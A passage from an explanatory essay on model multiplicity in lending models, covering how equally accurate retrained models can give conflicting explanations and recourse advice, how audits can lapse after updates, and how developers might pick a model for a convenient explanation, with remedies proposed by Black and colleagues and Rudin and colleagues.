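American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. According to Black and colleagues, the law normally requires only this explanation, and a lender has to justify how it makes decisions only when someone shows that its method disadvantages a legally protected group. A faithful explanation from one model may therefore satisfy the law, even if another model would have given a different one. But Black and colleagues think the law is also meant to prevent careless or arbitrary lending, and a reason that depends on a random seed is hard to reconcile with that aim. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a lender that can't justify its decisions also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

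People also use these reasons to improve their chances next time, so instability can harm them directly. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and savings, which have a correlation of 0.95, and approves anyone who scores at least 0. Model A gives income a weight of 0.82 and savings a weight of 0.18, while model B swaps the two weights. If an applicant is half a standard deviation below average on both income and savings, both models give a score of −0.5 and reject the application.

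Using model A, the lender tells her that raising her income by 0.61 standard deviations would be enough. She does so, but by then the lender has retrained and switched to model B. Her new score is −0.5 + 0.18 × 0.61, or −0.39, so the lender rejects her again. *Systemizing Multiplicity* describes the risk that an update invalidates earlier advice and wastes a person's effort.

The two models gave her the same result at first because her income and savings were equally low, and most people have similar levels of both. Following the advice gave her an unusually high income for her savings, and the models' predictions differ most for unusual people. Advice to change one feature can thus move people to the cases where equally good models differ. If she had raised both income and savings by half a standard deviation, both models would have approved her. *ElliCE* searches for advice of this kind.

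### Keeping an audit valid after an update

Some properties an auditor checks are guaranteed by the model's design. A model that never receives an applicant's gender can't use it directly, however often the lender retrains it. Learned properties, such as which prototypes a network has or how much weight a concept gets, can change with each retraining. Fairness can change too. Concept models of similar accuracy differed by several percentage points in how unequally they treated two age groups.

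Even a property that holds by design may not achieve what the auditor wanted. Black and colleagues point out that removing a protected characteristic can leave the predictions unchanged, because the model can reach the same results through other features. The auditor therefore has to recheck outcomes after every update.

An auditor could instead test the training procedure by retraining the model many times and checking every copy. Even if 20 copies all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) warns that training many copies can be an unreasonable burden for companies, and mentions dropout as a less computationally demanding way to estimate how much predictions vary. But dropout may make explanations look more stable than they are across retrainings. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, copies made with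 dropout scored concepts much more similarly than retrained models did.

Most organisations would find it simpler to treat each retrained model as new and keep the audited one in service until its replacement passes the same checks. Built-in explanations make those checks easier, because the auditor can compare the old and new prototypes or trees directly.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

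A developer who can choose among equally accurate models can also choose a convenient explanation. Black and colleagues warn that developers could look for a model whose inner workings seem acceptable but whose predictions are as troubling as before. They cite two credit models that made identical predictions, although one model's explanation referred to gender and the other's to income and tax payments.

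A developer may not need to retrain a model many times to get an explanation without a troubling feature. If the feature appears in the explanations of 95% of retrained models, a developer who trains 45 models has a 90% chance of getting at least one without it. Tests of faithfulness would not reveal this selection, because the chosen model's explanation could be true of that model. Someone who saw only the final model could not tell that the other 44 existed.

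Black and colleagues propose that developers write down in advance what an acceptable model must do besides being accurate, and justify each requirement. For a loan model, the criteria might be accuracy above 95%, reliance only on recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. Requirements meant to control outcomes should specify those outcomes directly, since a rule about inputs may not have the intended effect. Developers should also record the limits on their time, money and data, so that others can judge whether they searched hard enough for a better model.

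If several models still qualify, Black and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote, picking a model at random for each prediction, or picking one model at random for everyone. They distinguish a deliberate random choice from an arbitrary one that nobody considered. A single randomly chosen model keeps its own faithful explanation, but explaining a majority vote requires describing a collection of models.

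Outsiders can't tell from criteria set in advance how unusual the final explanation is. A developer could also report how many models qualified, how often the stated reason appeared among them, and the smallest and largest importance of each main feature across those models. Rudin and colleagues note that anyone with the full list of good models can also check whether a fairer model with the same accuracy exists.

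Fixing the criteria in advance conflicts with part of what Rudin and colleagues recommend. They value interactive tools partly because the tools let experts find a model that fits knowledge they hadn't specified beforehand. Choosing a model this way makes sense when the expert has independent grounds for the choice, such as knowing that a coloured square isn't part of a bird. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues wrote that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and experts often can't say what they would distrust until they see it.

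Experts who choose among equally accurate models may later treat the chosen model as evidence for what they already believed. The judge who suspected District N of delaying its cases could look through equally accurate trees and pick one that splits on District N. That tree might be a good model to use, but the split would not be new evidence that the district was slow, because the judge's suspicion determined the choice.
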